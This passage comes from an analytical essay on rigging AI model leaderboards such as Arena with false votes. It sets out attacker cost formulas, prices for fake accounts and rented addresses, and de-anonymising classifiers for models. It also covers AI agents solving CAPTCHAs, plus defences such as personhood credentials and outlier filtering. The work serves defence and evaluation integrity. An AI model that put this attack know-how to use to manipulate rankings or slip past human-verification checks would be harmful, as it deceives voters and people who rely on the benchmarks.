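1.96 × 173.7 / √(Np(1 − p))

The simple formula gives ±10.6 for the leader and ±4.8 for the second model, close to the published ±10 and ±5. For the model with 194,909 votes, it gives ±1.6, about half the published ±3, so it fits the oldest models less well. The estimates are also rough because Arena gives extra weight to rare pairings.

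Small changes like these would be hard to notice. By 22 November, the top model on Arena led the second by 7 points, up from 4 a few days earlier. If these were the same two models both times, ordinary voting had moved the gap by almost as much as the attack on the leader would need to.

Additional real votes protect a model's score less against a shift that exceeds the margin of error than against a shift of fixed size. The number of false votes needed to move the score by a fixed amount grows in proportion to N, the model's number of real votes. But the margin shrinks as N grows, so the number needed to move the score by one full margin grows only with the square root of N. Quadrupling the real votes only doubles the number of false votes needed to move the score by one margin.

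Honest votes gradually reduce a bought lead, as they do a lucky score from private testing, so a laboratory has to keep buying votes to stay ahead. The 36 false votes that raise a newly listed model's score by 10 points add only half a point once the model has 20,000 real votes.

Smaller leaderboards may never collect enough votes to correct a false lead. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows a ranking from 21 December with 52,096 votes across 178 models. First place had a score of 1503 from 179 votes, and second place had 1502 from 425. Two or three false votes could have swapped them. Readers could see from the margins, ±47 and ±31, that the order meant very little.

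## What rate limits add to the cost of an attack

A rate limit forces a cheat to spread false votes over more accounts or network addresses, which cost money, but it doesn't stop anyone from casting them. The protection depends on how tight the limit is, what an account costs and how long the cheat can wait.

### A formula for the cost

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the cost of an attack as a sum of three terms:

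cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c(account) + N × c(action) + c(detector)

In the first term, N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the most that one account may take, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole account. Multiplying by c(account), the price of one account, gives the total spent on accounts. In the study's simulation, moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 45,000 interactions. An attacker would need 2,250 accounts if each were limited to 20 interactions, or 450 if the limit were 100.

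The second term is whatever the cheat must pay per action, such as a fee for solving a puzzle. It is close to zero for a script on a site without such checks.

The third term is the one-time cost of learning to recognise the target model. The researchers assumed that the attacker collects 50 answers to each prompt from each of 30 models. At the API prices they used, this costs about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. A laboratory that can look up its own model's answers in its records avoids this cost.

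Without a limit, one account is enough and the $440 is almost the whole bill.

An "action" in the formula can be an interaction or a vote, and the arena's choice between them greatly changes how many accounts an attacker needs. The simulated attack on Gemini's rank used only 696 reported votes. If the arena limited each account to 20 votes but left interactions unlimited, the attacker would need 35 accounts instead of 2,250, or about 145 after allowing for votes cast by mistake. An arena could base its limit on interactions and still let visitors chat as long as they like, by counting only the votes from each account's first 20 interactions.

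### What an account costs

*Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from the University of Cambridge, gives the best recent figures for what sellers charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. The average is $0.26 in the US, compared with $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and the rules require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. An arena that accepts phone numbers from any country gains nothing from Japan's high price, because a cheat can use British numbers.

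If an arena added a text-message check, attackers could probably get past it cheaply. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, says that one SIM card works for hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost from services in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and make their profit on the rest. His colleague Jon Roozenbeek, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, calls the costs "absolutely trivial".

Some purchases fail, however. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. If sellers kept the money for failed attempts, a check priced at $0.26 would cost about $1.24 per working account with the first provider and about $0.29 with the second.

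Arena asks only for a Google login or an email address, and the closest prices for those are over a decade old. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes a ten-month study in which the three and their colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts. The slides from that study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), list ordinary email accounts at $5 to $8 per thousand. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for $85 per thousand, according to *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the prices.

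Maleki and colleagues mainly argue that an arena can overestimate what a cheat pays, because several accounts can share one phone number. In the 2014 study, groups of five or more accounts sharing a number made up 58% of the abusive accounts. Assuming that each account needed its own number overstated the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

In the Gemini example, buying a separate US text-message check for each of the 2,250 accounts would cost about $598, including small charges for each account's email address and puzzle. If every five accounts shared a $0.42 SIM card, the total would fall to about $202. An arena could remove this saving by allowing only one account per number, which would not affect a visitor with one account but would shut out people who share a phone.

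Criminals resell hijacked accounts at $1 to $30 each, according to *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023). Established social media accounts cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found a median asking price of $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok. Sellers build large followings on many of these accounts, but followers are no use for voting in an arena.

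### The bill for two campaigns

The table shows the cost of the accounts needed for the 45,000-interaction attack and for a campaign of 1,000 indirect votes. An indirect voter can use every battle, so 1,000 votes take only 1,000 interactions. The limits in the table apply for the life of the account. The first three rows use round numbers for illustration.

| Price of one account | 45,000 interactions, limit 20 (2,250 accounts) | 45,000 interactions, limit 100 (450 accounts) | 1,000 indirect votes, limit 20 (50 accounts) | 1,000 indirect votes, limit 100 (10 accounts) |
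|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $225 | $45 | $5 | $1 |
| $1 | $2,250 | $450 | $50 | $10 |
| $10 | $22,500 | $4,500 | $500 | $100 |
| Email account, 2014: $0.005 | $11 | $2 | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Phone-verified Google account, 2013–14: $0.085 | $191 | $38 | $4.25 | $0.85 |
| US text-message check: $0.26 | $585 | $117 | $13 | $2.60 |
| WhatsApp text-message check: $1.02 | $2,295 | $459 | $51 | $10 |
| Hijacked account: $1–30 | $2,250–67,500 | $450–13,500 | $50–1,500 | $10–300 |

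If each account costs as much as a US text-message check, the accounts for the larger attack cost about as much as a cheap laptop in total, and those for the smaller one cost less than lunch.

A thousand indirect votes would do little on Arena's main text leaderboard but could matter on a small one. They would add 2% to a leaderboard with 50,000 votes, enough to gain two or three places in the simulation by Fleisig and colleagues. Adding 2% to the main leaderboard would take about 185,000 votes. With a limit of 20 votes per account, that would require 9,250 accounts, which would cost about $2,400 at the US price.

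Rate limits add the least to the cost of an attack around a launch, when an arena may show the new model more often. If the target appears in a fifth of battles, 696 votes take 3,480 interactions and 174 accounts, which cost $45. By the earlier estimate, tying Arena's newly listed leader in mid-November would have taken about 40 votes against it. If the leader appeared in a fifth of battles, that would take 200 interactions from ten accounts, which would cost $2.60. Even at $10 per account, the total would be only $100.

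X's Community Notes has a similar weakness. Volunteers rate short corrections to misleading posts, and X publishes those that people with different views find helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of the lower-quality notes over the publication threshold. When so few ratings are enough, limiting how many each account can give achieves little. Most of the effort in their simulated attack went into preparing the accounts, each of which first rated 100 other notes so that the group would appear to hold different views.

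### What waiting does to a limit

A daily limit on votes per account lets an attacker use fewer accounts by spreading the attack over more days, because each account can vote again the next day. If the attacker needs N votes and each account can cast m per day, an attack lasting d days needs ⌈N/(m × d)⌉ accounts. Under a lifetime limit, taking longer doesn't reduce the number of accounts needed.

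| Time available | 45,000 interactions, 20 a day | 45,000 interactions, 100 a day | 1,000 indirect votes, 20 a day | 1,000 indirect votes, 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,250 | 450 | 50 | 10 |
| 7 days | 322 | 65 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 days | 75 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 days | 25 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker with a month can carry out the larger attack from 75 accounts, which cost $19.50 in total at the US price. According to Arena's help page, users who reach a rate limit can only wait for it to reset.

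Waiting also weakens an attack, because honest votes keep arriving and each false vote then moves the score less. A new model may also appear less often after its first weeks. A daily limit would hinder a bettor who decides to cheat the day before a market settles much more than it would hinder a fan with no deadline.

Account limits also do little if people can vote without an account. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the company now marks as out of date, names Sybil attacks as a concern and mentions plans for an optional login, but a cheat could decline to log in. Arena gives logged-out visitors lower limits, but it has to recognise them by something other than an account, such as their network address.

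A daily limit per address would add a few hundred dollars at most to the cost of an attack, unless the arena also blocked rented addresses. Min and colleagues suggest that such limits could stop a cheat who votes only when the target model appears. With one address and a limit of 20 interactions a day, that cheat would need more than six years to complete 45,000 interactions. But the slides by Thomas and colleagues list a price of $250 a month for 15,000 to 30,000 rented addresses. With 15,000, the cheat could finish in one day by using each address three times. A strict limit could also lock out honest students whose whole university shares an address.

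Loosening an address limit can make an attack much cheaper. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, allowed two servers per address until February 2023 and eight by that July. Maleki and colleagues calculate that controlling a quarter of the servers in one role would have taken 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. The cost of the attack fell by 8% to 72%, depending on the cost of an address relative to that of running a server. An arena account costs almost nothing to run, so raising its limit from 20 to 100 would cut the cost of the accounts by the full 80%.

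### Charging for each action

An arena can also make every interaction or vote more expensive, most simply with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2014, services that paid people to solve them charged $0.70 per thousand and got more than 95% right, according to Thomas and colleagues. At that price, requiring a puzzle each time would add $31.50 to the cost of 45,000 interactions and $0.70 to the cost of 1,000 indirect votes. Even if the price had since risen tenfold, the puzzles would add only $315 to the cost of the 45,000 interactions.

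Puzzles take up honest visitors' time. If each vote had required a ten-second puzzle, the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would have taken visitors more than 25,000 extra hours.

If an attacker hires people instead of running a script, the workers' wages go in the same term of the formula. At the $0.06 per interaction assumed earlier, 45,000 interactions would cost $2,700, which is more than the accounts cost in most rows of the table.

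A rule against repeated prompts looks much more powerful. The paper that gives the cost formula assumes that a cheat who needs a new prompt for every action would also have to train a new detector for each prompt, at $2.20 each. Identification alone would then cost $99,000 for the larger attack and $2,200 for the 1,000 indirect votes. The paper acknowledges that the rule wouldn't work if the model had a hidden signal that the cheat could detect.

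Min and colleagues found that a cheat can use the same detector on new prompts. In their test on the live site, one program correctly identified 161 of 180 answers to new prompts and 167 of 180 answers to prompts from its training. In a larger test with new prompts, it named the right model 79% of the time, or 77% after training on half as many prompts.

Such a program is also cheap to train. Min and colleagues collected answers to 4,000 prompts from each of 25 models. At the highest API price and the answer length used in the $440 estimate, those 100,000 answers would cost about $256. Covering 129 models at the same rate would cost about $1,300, though the program would probably be less accurate with so many models to tell apart. Once the program exists, the only cost of a new prompt is writing it, which AI can do for a fraction of a cent.

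A cheat might not need many new prompts. Only battles that end in a vote affect the ranking, so 200 prompts spread evenly over 696 votes would each appear three or four times, or about 14 times if the cheat's mistaken votes are included. Arena's filter limits the most repeated prompts and might miss these. Rejecting every repeated prompt would catch them but would also discard honest votes on common questions.

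### Where a limit reaches honest voters

Most people vote so rarely that a limit of 20 votes would never affect them. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site's method, reports that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes on the site by January 2024, an average of 2.7 each. This average doesn't show whether a small number of heavy users cast a large share of the votes.

*3D Arena* (2025) reports how many votes users cast on a site that ranks models that generate three-dimensional objects. The site's 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes in about a year, with a median of 8 per user and a mean of 15.2. About 35% cast between 11 and 50 votes, and 3.7%, or about 300 users, cast more than 50.

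The paper that gives the cost formula suggests setting the limit from honest users' behaviour, for example at the median. On 3D Arena, a lifetime limit at the median of eight votes per user would be a mistake, because the site would lose at least 47% of its votes. A lifetime limit of 50 would affect only the 300 heaviest users, and the 45,000-interaction attack would still need 900 accounts if the limit counted interactions. A daily limit at the median would do less harm because heavy users could return the next day, but an attacker could also reuse the same accounts each day.

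A limit on interactions affects honest people sooner than a limit on votes, because most battles end without a vote. Someone who asks 20 questions before finding a clear winner would lose their vote if only the first 19 interactions counted. Very low limits also leave each account with too few votes for a filter to classify it.

### The total against the prize

An arena could require a US text-message check, limit each account to 20 lifetime interactions and require a puzzle before every interaction. The 45,000-interaction attack would then cost about $1,060 by the formula, made up of $585 for accounts, $440 for identification and $31.50 for puzzles. On Google Play, 700 ratings would have cost $530 to $580 at the average prices sellers charged in 2017. Those prices included the seller's labour and profit, which the arena estimate leaves out.

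App stores have a stricter limit, allowing each account only one rating per app. An arena could similarly count only one vote per account for each model. But the Gemini attack would then need only about 700 accounts, far fewer than under a limit of 20 interactions, and an indirect voter could still use each account to vote on many other models.

A bill of $1,060 might deter a fan, or a bettor in a market too small for a large bet. It wouldn't deter the bettor in the earlier example, for whom false votes could be worth up to $62,500. Even a limit of one interaction per account wouldn't deter that bettor, because the 45,000 US text-message checks required would cost $11,700.

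An arena cannot count on each new prompt costing an attacker $2.20, because Min and colleagues' program works on new prompts. If each did cost that much, the attack would cost about $100,000 and the bettor would lose money. With a limit of 20, the attack would cost more than the bettor could win only if each account cost more than about $28, which is over 100 times the price of a US text-message check.

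## What account verification stops, and what it does not

To make fake accounts expensive enough to deter a bettor, an arena has to require something harder to get than a phone number, and each added requirement turns away some honest voters.

Stronger account verification makes it harder for one person to hold many accounts. It doesn't stop many real people from each selling a few votes, because they would pass even a perfect test of whether they are real.

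### From an email link to an identity document

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reviews the checks that websites use to keep out fake users. The table combines this review with the account prices given earlier. It also includes device attestation, in which a phone's hardware confirms that a request comes from a genuine device with unaltered software.

| Check | What a pass shows | What an attacker needs | Whom it burdens or shuts out |
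|---|---|---|---|
| Email link | Someone can read an inbox | Another inbox, for about a cent or less | Hardly anyone |
| Social login, such as Google | Another company has accepted the account | Another account with that company | People without such an account, or in countries that block the company |
| Text message | Someone received a code at a phone number | $0.26 in the US, less in Britain | People who share a phone or won't give their number |
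| Device attestation | The request comes from a genuine device | Another phone, or several accounts on one phone | People with old or modified devices, and many desktop users |
| Payment | Someone has a working card | The fee and a supply of virtual cards | People with little money or no card |
| Identity document | Someone presented a document that looked valid | A stolen, borrowed or forged document | About 850 million people without official ID, and anyone who wants to stay anonymous |
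| Personhood credential | An issuer believes the holder is a distinct person | Other people's credentials | Anyone the issuer cannot or will not enrol |

A good check burdens an attacker much more than an honest voter. Most people already have an email address and a phone number, so they can easily provide one of each. An attacker needs thousands, but these are easy to obtain. Adler and colleagues conclude that even requiring a unique phone number or hardware key for every account does not show that two accounts belong to two people, because neither is scarce enough.

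An arena that uses social login relies on another company to judge whether an account is genuine. Google sees far more of an account's history than an arena does, and it can ask for a second proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. But fake accounts that Google misses can also be used to log in to the arena, and some of the workers who sold app reviews said they ran thousands of Google accounts.

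Adler and colleagues point out that fees fall hardest on poorer users and don't stop abuse that earns more than the fee. Arena voters also work for free, and few people would pay to do that. Requiring a valid card without charging it is easier on honest users, but an attacker can use virtual cards. A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee, though an attacker who escaped detection would get it back too.

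Identity documents are much weaker proof than they look. Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that attackers can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Stolen documents are also plentiful. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, describes a single breach at a company that handles them.

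In late July 2026, an attack hit nearly 500 users of the US site of Polymarket, one of the sites where people bet on Arena's leaderboard, according to Torpey (2026) in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts*. Anyone who tried to open a new account with an existing trader's details, such as a stolen Social Security number, reportedly landed in that trader's live account. If an arena collected identity documents, thieves could try to steal them there too, and that is a lot of risk to ask visitors to accept just to compare two chatbots.

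### AI agents at the sign-up page

AI most weakens checks that test what a visitor can do. By 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, AI could solve CAPTCHAs and change a person's appearance during a video call. They expected websites to recognise AI agents at first by their unusual behaviour, but to find this harder as agents learned to imitate people. Agents have become far more capable since then, so an operator should no longer treat a solved puzzle, a matching selfie or natural mouse movements as good evidence that a visitor is human.

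Companies now sell products meant to address this problem. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools that combine liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera, with cryptographic credentials and a way to verify AI agents. The launch suggests that businesses are worried, but it doesn't show how often agents get through ordinary sign-up pages.

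An agent can fill in a sign-up form, but it still needs a phone number to receive the code. Suppose a worker earning $2 an hour takes five minutes to open an account. Opening the 2,250 accounts for the 45,000-interaction attack would take about 188 hours and cost $375 in wages, plus $585 for US text-message checks. An agent could remove nearly all of the wages but not the $585, cutting the total by about two-fifths before the cost of running the agent. Where an arena asks only for an email address, labour is nearly the whole cost, so an agent could remove a much larger share of it.

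### What the app stores' requirements achieved

Google Play required reviewers to have an account with a device registered to it and to have installed the app, but fraud continued. In their FairPlay study, Rahman and colleagues found hundreds of apps with signs of fraud that Google's screening had missed.

The requirements did encourage fraud workers to reuse their accounts. The researchers obtained the names of 15 accounts from people who sold reviews. These accounts had posted 1,969 reviews of 201 apps, about 131 per account. Google may have gained more from such long records than from any accounts the requirements kept out.

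An arena could easily copy the account requirement by making people log in before they vote. It would then have a record for each voter, but a cheat would have little reason to reuse accounts as cheap as Arena's.

The device requirement is much harder to copy on the open web. A web page usually cannot read a permanent identifier from a visitor's computer, and clearing the browser's stored data can make the same machine look new. An arena could accept votes only through a phone app, but it would lose people who test models at their desks, including many programmers. The app also would not prevent several accounts from sharing a phone. Most of the app-store workers who had their own devices used at most eight accounts per phone. At eight per phone, 2,250 accounts would need 282 phones. Allowing only one account per phone would raise that to 2,250 phones, but would shut out families who share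 a phone.

An arena has an equivalent of Google's installation requirement, since a visitor cannot vote until the site has produced two answers. That doesn't prove the visitor read them, just as installing an app didn't prove that a reviewer had used it.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explains the underlying distinction between identity, which sets people apart by their attributes, and personhood, which gives every real person the same right to take part. An arena needs to count people, which doesn't require knowing their names.

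Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a credential. The issuer, such as a government or a company, must give each person at most one. The issuer and the websites where the holder uses it must also be unable to trace the holder's activity, even if they share their records with each other.

One way to meet both requirements works like this:

1. The issuer checks that an applicant is real and has not enrolled before. It can use an official document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people who have already enrolled.
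2. The applicant's device creates a secret key, s, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list.
3. To open an arena account, the holder uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the holder has the secret key for some entry on the list, but not which entry.
4. The device also computes a number, t = f(s, arena), from the secret key and the arena's name. The arena stores t and refuses a second account with the same number.

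Nobody can feasibly derive the secret key from t. The same holder would give another website a different number, so the two sites could not match their records. An arena could also recognise a banned cheat's credential if the cheat came back.

The limit applies to each issuer separately. If an arena accepted credentials from three issuers, one person could open up to three accounts, and the 2,250 accounts for the larger attack would need at least 750 people. Adler and colleagues accept this weakness because a single issuer would have too much power over who could take part online. They also want credentials to expire, or holders to verify themselves again periodically, to make stolen or sold credentials less useful.

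The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography, as was the case when the paper was written. Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind the largest existing scheme. The paper says it endorses no particular system, and it discusses how credentials can be stolen, sold or lent.

### Credentials for sale and for rent

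The largest scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin. It issues a World ID after a metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises. World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, by its own count, and Biometric Update put the number of verified people at over 17 million in January 2026. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the company made World ID available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026.

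Most arena visitors would have to make a special trip to enrol with World, which scans people's irises with devices called Orbs. When World expanded to Britain, it put Orbs in shopping malls and on high streets, according to Fortune (2025). Access may get worse, since Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports layoffs and plans to shrink in most of the company's markets. In Thailand, the authorities ordered the company's local representative to stop collecting iris data and delete what it held on 1.2 million people, according to Biometric Update. Some people may also fail the scan. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders can make iris recognition less accurate, and that alcohol may too.

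People were buying and selling World's verifications before the project had fully launched. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* relays a report that people in China, where the service did not operate, were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. The company replied that the main problem was people selling World IDs they had already verified. In either case, a real person had passed the scan and someone else got the account. According to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*, the online investigator ZachXBT has since renewed the black-market allegation.

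People who enrol for money are likely to consider selling. In a remark repeated by EPIC, a US privacy group, a Nairobi bus-station worker said of an Orb booth in 2023, "The money will help me." In February 2025 Brazil's data protection authority banned the company behind the Orb from paying for iris data, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025).

World's main defence against the resale of World IDs is a selfie check called Face Auth. In *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*, Haig explains that the user takes a selfie on the device that stores their enrolment data and can use the World ID only if the images match. This should stop a buyer who never meets the seller again, but not one whose seller agrees to take a selfie whenever the buyer needs it.

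At $30 each, credentials for the larger attack would cost $67,500, slightly more than the $62,500 the bettor could gain from false votes. That would be a success for verification, since the same accounts cost $585 with a US text-message check. The protection is much weaker around a launch. If the target appeared in a fifth of battles, the attack would need 174 credentials, costing $5,220. Tying the newly listed leader would take ten, costing $300.

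A cheat might also rent credentials. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied Idena, a blockchain project that tried to give each person one account. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes. Simultaneous testing was one of Douceur's conditions for preventing Sybil attacks, and it worked well against multiple accounts. The study found that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, and estimated that even unusually quick people could handle only two or three accounts.

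Idena also tried to prevent account sales. It locked a fifth of each member's rewards, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A seller could therefore sell an account and immediately destroy it by withdrawing the locked rewards, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Operators got around this by repeatedly paying members to solve the puzzles themselves and hand over access to their accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%.

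Nikulin founded Idena and Berman held its tokens, but the study reports a failure of their own project, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated the result out of self-interest. Idena paid people for holding an account, whereas arena voters earn nothing, so an operator would have no income until someone bought votes. If people rented out their credentials for $2 to $14 each, the 2,250 accounts would cost $4,500 to $31,500, which the bettor could easily afford.

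### Real people who sell their own votes

A vote buyer can pay people to vote from their own accounts. If 2,250 people each used their own credential for 20 interactions, at the $0.06 per interaction assumed earlier, they would earn $1.20 each. The campaign would cost $2,700 in wages, a twenty-fifth of the price of buying their credentials. Expiry dates and selfie checks would not stop it, because each account would be used by its rightful owner.

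The recruits would need software to recognise the target model, or instructions to ask questions that suit it. Finding 2,250 people with credentials would also take work, and many might want more than $1.20. But the paid reviewers on Amazon show that ordinary customers will cooperate for a reward, and one app-review company claimed to have 15,000 real users.

Companies can also get false opinions from real users without paying them. Rahman and colleagues found apps that pestered their users to post positive reviews and to install and review other apps. These reviewers would have met all of Google's requirements. An AI company could similarly pressure its customers or employees to vote for its model.

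A secret ballot makes votes harder to sell because sellers cannot prove how they voted. Arena, however, reveals both models' names immediately after a vote, so a voter can take a screenshot as proof, much as app reviewers do to get paid. An arena could hide the names or reveal them much later, but many visitors probably enjoy finding out which model they chose. A buyer could also have recruits install software that records or casts their votes, so eliminating the screenshot proof would only make vote-buying less convenient.

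Verified people can also let AI vote for them. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, has proposed letting users delegate their World IDs to AI agents, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies. The credential would then show that a person was responsible for the agent, but not that anyone had read the two answers. An arena would need a separate rule against such votes, and that rule would be hard to enforce.

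### How login could change an honest ranking

Requiring an account can change who votes and what they ask, even without fraud. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommends requiring login as the best way to make accounts more expensive, but warns that people may use an arena differently once they no longer feel anonymous.

Requiring voters to log in could change the rankings more than an attack would. As an invented example, suppose half of an arena's votes come from people who would leave if they had to log in. They prefer model A to model B 45% of the time, while the other voters prefer A 55% of the time. The models are tied when everyone votes, but A leads by 35 points once login is required. That is more than three times the gap that the simulated attack on Gemini's rank had to close.

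Verification could also change what people ask. Someone might ask an anonymous site about an illness or a problem at work, but not a site that knows their email address. Arena's FAQ says it may include conversations in public research datasets and share them with model makers, after removing information that could identify the user. A cautious person might still ask something less personal. A personhood credential should cause less self-censorship because the arena never learns the voter's name, but only if voters believe that.

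Arena could investigate this with votes it already has, by calculating one ranking from logged-in visitors and another from everyone else. The comparison would be imperfect because people who choose to log in may differ from those who would log in only if required, and false votes could be more common among logged-out visitors. A better test would require login for a random tenth of new visitors, then compare them with the other new visitors on how many leave, what those who stay ask and how they vote.

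### An open crowd or a known panel

An arena could instead recruit its voters, check who they are and pay them for their time, but the pay must not depend on which model they choose. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, known voters give an operator more control over qualifications, demographics and incentives, while an open crowd comes closer to how people really use AI. Paid voters also have to invent questions on demand. The choice of panel matters too. The paper cites research in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated AI-written text very differently from how schoolteachers did.

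A verified panel is not automatically harder to corrupt than an open arena. Suppose 500 verified people cast 1,000 votes on a new model, two each, and the model wins 60% of its battles. If 18 of them were bribed to always choose the model, their 36 votes would raise its score by about 10 points. The same increase in an open arena would take almost the same number of false votes.

The panel's advantage comes from choosing its members at random. If the operator draws 500 members from a pool of 100,000 verified people, a buyer who wants 18 of them on the panel has to bribe about 3,600 people before the draw. In an open arena, the buyer needs only 18 recruits. The protection disappears if the membership list leaks or if members answer a public offer of money, so the operator should keep the list private and draw new members often.

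Cost limits how much a panel can do. If panelists are paid $15 an hour and each battle takes two minutes, a vote costs $0.50. A thousand votes on one model would cost $500 and give a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 19,300 votes, or nearly $9,700. Collecting as many votes as Arena's text leaderboard has would cost about $4.6 million. An arena could afford a panel to check a few leading models, but would probably still need its open crowd to rank the rest.

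## Whether outlier filtering can find bought votes

An arena can also let people vote freely and afterwards use outlier filtering, which discards votes or accounts whose pattern differs from that of ordinary voters. Honest visitors don't have to do anything extra, and the filter could catch real people who pass account verification but sell their votes. But it works only if bought votes look different from honest ones.

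### Fraud workers with shared histories

App-store researchers had some of their best results when they looked at which reviewers kept turning up together. Rahman and colleagues built FairPlay around fraud workers' habit of reusing accounts. For each app, FairPlay counts how many apps each pair of reviewers has in common. It then searches the reviews from consecutive days for groups with a high average count. For a group of n reviewers, the average is

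ρ = (sum of the counts for all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The researchers treated a group as suspicious if ρ was at least 3. One weather app had a group of 37 reviewers, and each pair had 115 to 164 apps in common.

FairPlay combines these groups with other clues, such as spikes in positive reviews, complaints from genuine users and an odd ratio of installs to ratings. In a test on 201 apps that known fraud accounts had reviewed and 200 honest ones, it classified 97.74% correctly, wrongly flagging 1.01% of the honest apps and missing 3.52% of the fraudulent ones. The honest apps came from well-known media companies and similar businesses, so the test was easier than classifying every app in a store.

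FairPlay then flagged 372 of 1,600 ordinary apps, or 23%. Nobody knows how many of these had really bought reviews. Of the flagged apps, 93.3% had at least one suspicious group of reviewers, but that is partly because FairPlay uses such groups to flag apps.

Other researchers have looked for lockstep behaviour, in which many accounts do the same thing at about the same time. For *Erasing Labor with Labor*, Singh, Desur and colleagues (2022) collected 319,198 reviews of 60 apps that reward users for installing other apps. The reviews came from 301,188 people, so most had reviewed only one of the 60, and looking for people who had reviewed the same several apps would have been of little use. The researchers instead used a program that flags an app when its number of favourable reviews jumps from one period to the next.

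Of the 50 most suspicious clusters of favourable reviews, 47 contained pairs of near-identical reviews. These reviews were very short phrases, such as "good app" and "very good app", which honest people also write. The researchers had no list of known fakes to check against, so the result doesn't show how many of the reviewers were paid.

### Evidence from inside the phone

The most accurate of these detectors used data that no arena has. For *RacketStore* (2021), Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues paid fraud workers and ordinary Android users to install a monitoring app. The app had 943 installs on 803 devices, and fraud workers controlled 580 of those devices. Every five seconds the app recorded which program was on the screen, and every two minutes it recorded which accounts were registered on the device.

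| Measure | Fraud workers' devices | Ordinary users' devices |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail accounts, median | 21 | 2 |
| Gmail accounts, highest | 163 | 10 |
| Reviews posted per device, average | 208.9 | 1.9 |
| Apps installed per day, average | 15.9 | 3.9 |
| Days between installing and reviewing an app, average | 10.4 | 85.1 |

The last figure for ordinary users comes from only 35 reviews, but the other differences are so large that a program should be able to use them easily. Hernandez and colleagues trained one to classify whether each app was on a device for promotion or for personal use. It achieved an F1 score of 99.72%, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are really fraudulent, with recall, the share of fraudulent cases that the program flags.

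This score slightly overstates how well the program works. Of the 3,339 cases in the test, 2,994 were suspicious, so calling every case suspicious would have scored 94.6%. When the researchers balanced the two groups, the program still scored 98.76%, while calling every case suspicious would have scored only 67%. They also tested only clear cases. The suspicious apps were ones that workers had advertised for promotion and that appeared on at least five workers' devices but no ordinary user's. The ordinary apps had at least 15,000 reviews and appeared on no worker's device.

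A second program classified whole devices as belonging to workers or to ordinary users, with an F1 score of 95.29%. That is impressive because 123 of the 178 workers' devices in the test also showed signs of personal use, and people who promote apps from their everyday phones leave the reviews that look most genuine.

The two most useful clues for judging an app came from data on the device: how many of its accounts had reviewed the app and how soon after installation they did so. Hernandez and colleagues point out that app stores do not publish enough data for outsiders to run these checks, and suggest building them into the store's own app. The checks could run on the phone and report only suspicious activity, to protect users' privacy. To avoid detection, workers would have to use fewer accounts per device, wait longer before posting and keep unwanted apps installed, all of which would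 reduce their income.

### The signals an arena has

A website that collects votes sees much less than a phone does, but it can still record how each visitor uses the site.

| Signal | What might look suspicious | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account and network address | Many accounts opened together or from one address | Students share addresses, and cheats can rent new ones |
| Timing | Votes cast too fast for anyone to have read the answers | A script can wait |
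| Prompts | Many accounts asking nearly the same thing | Honest people repeat common questions, and AI can vary false ones |
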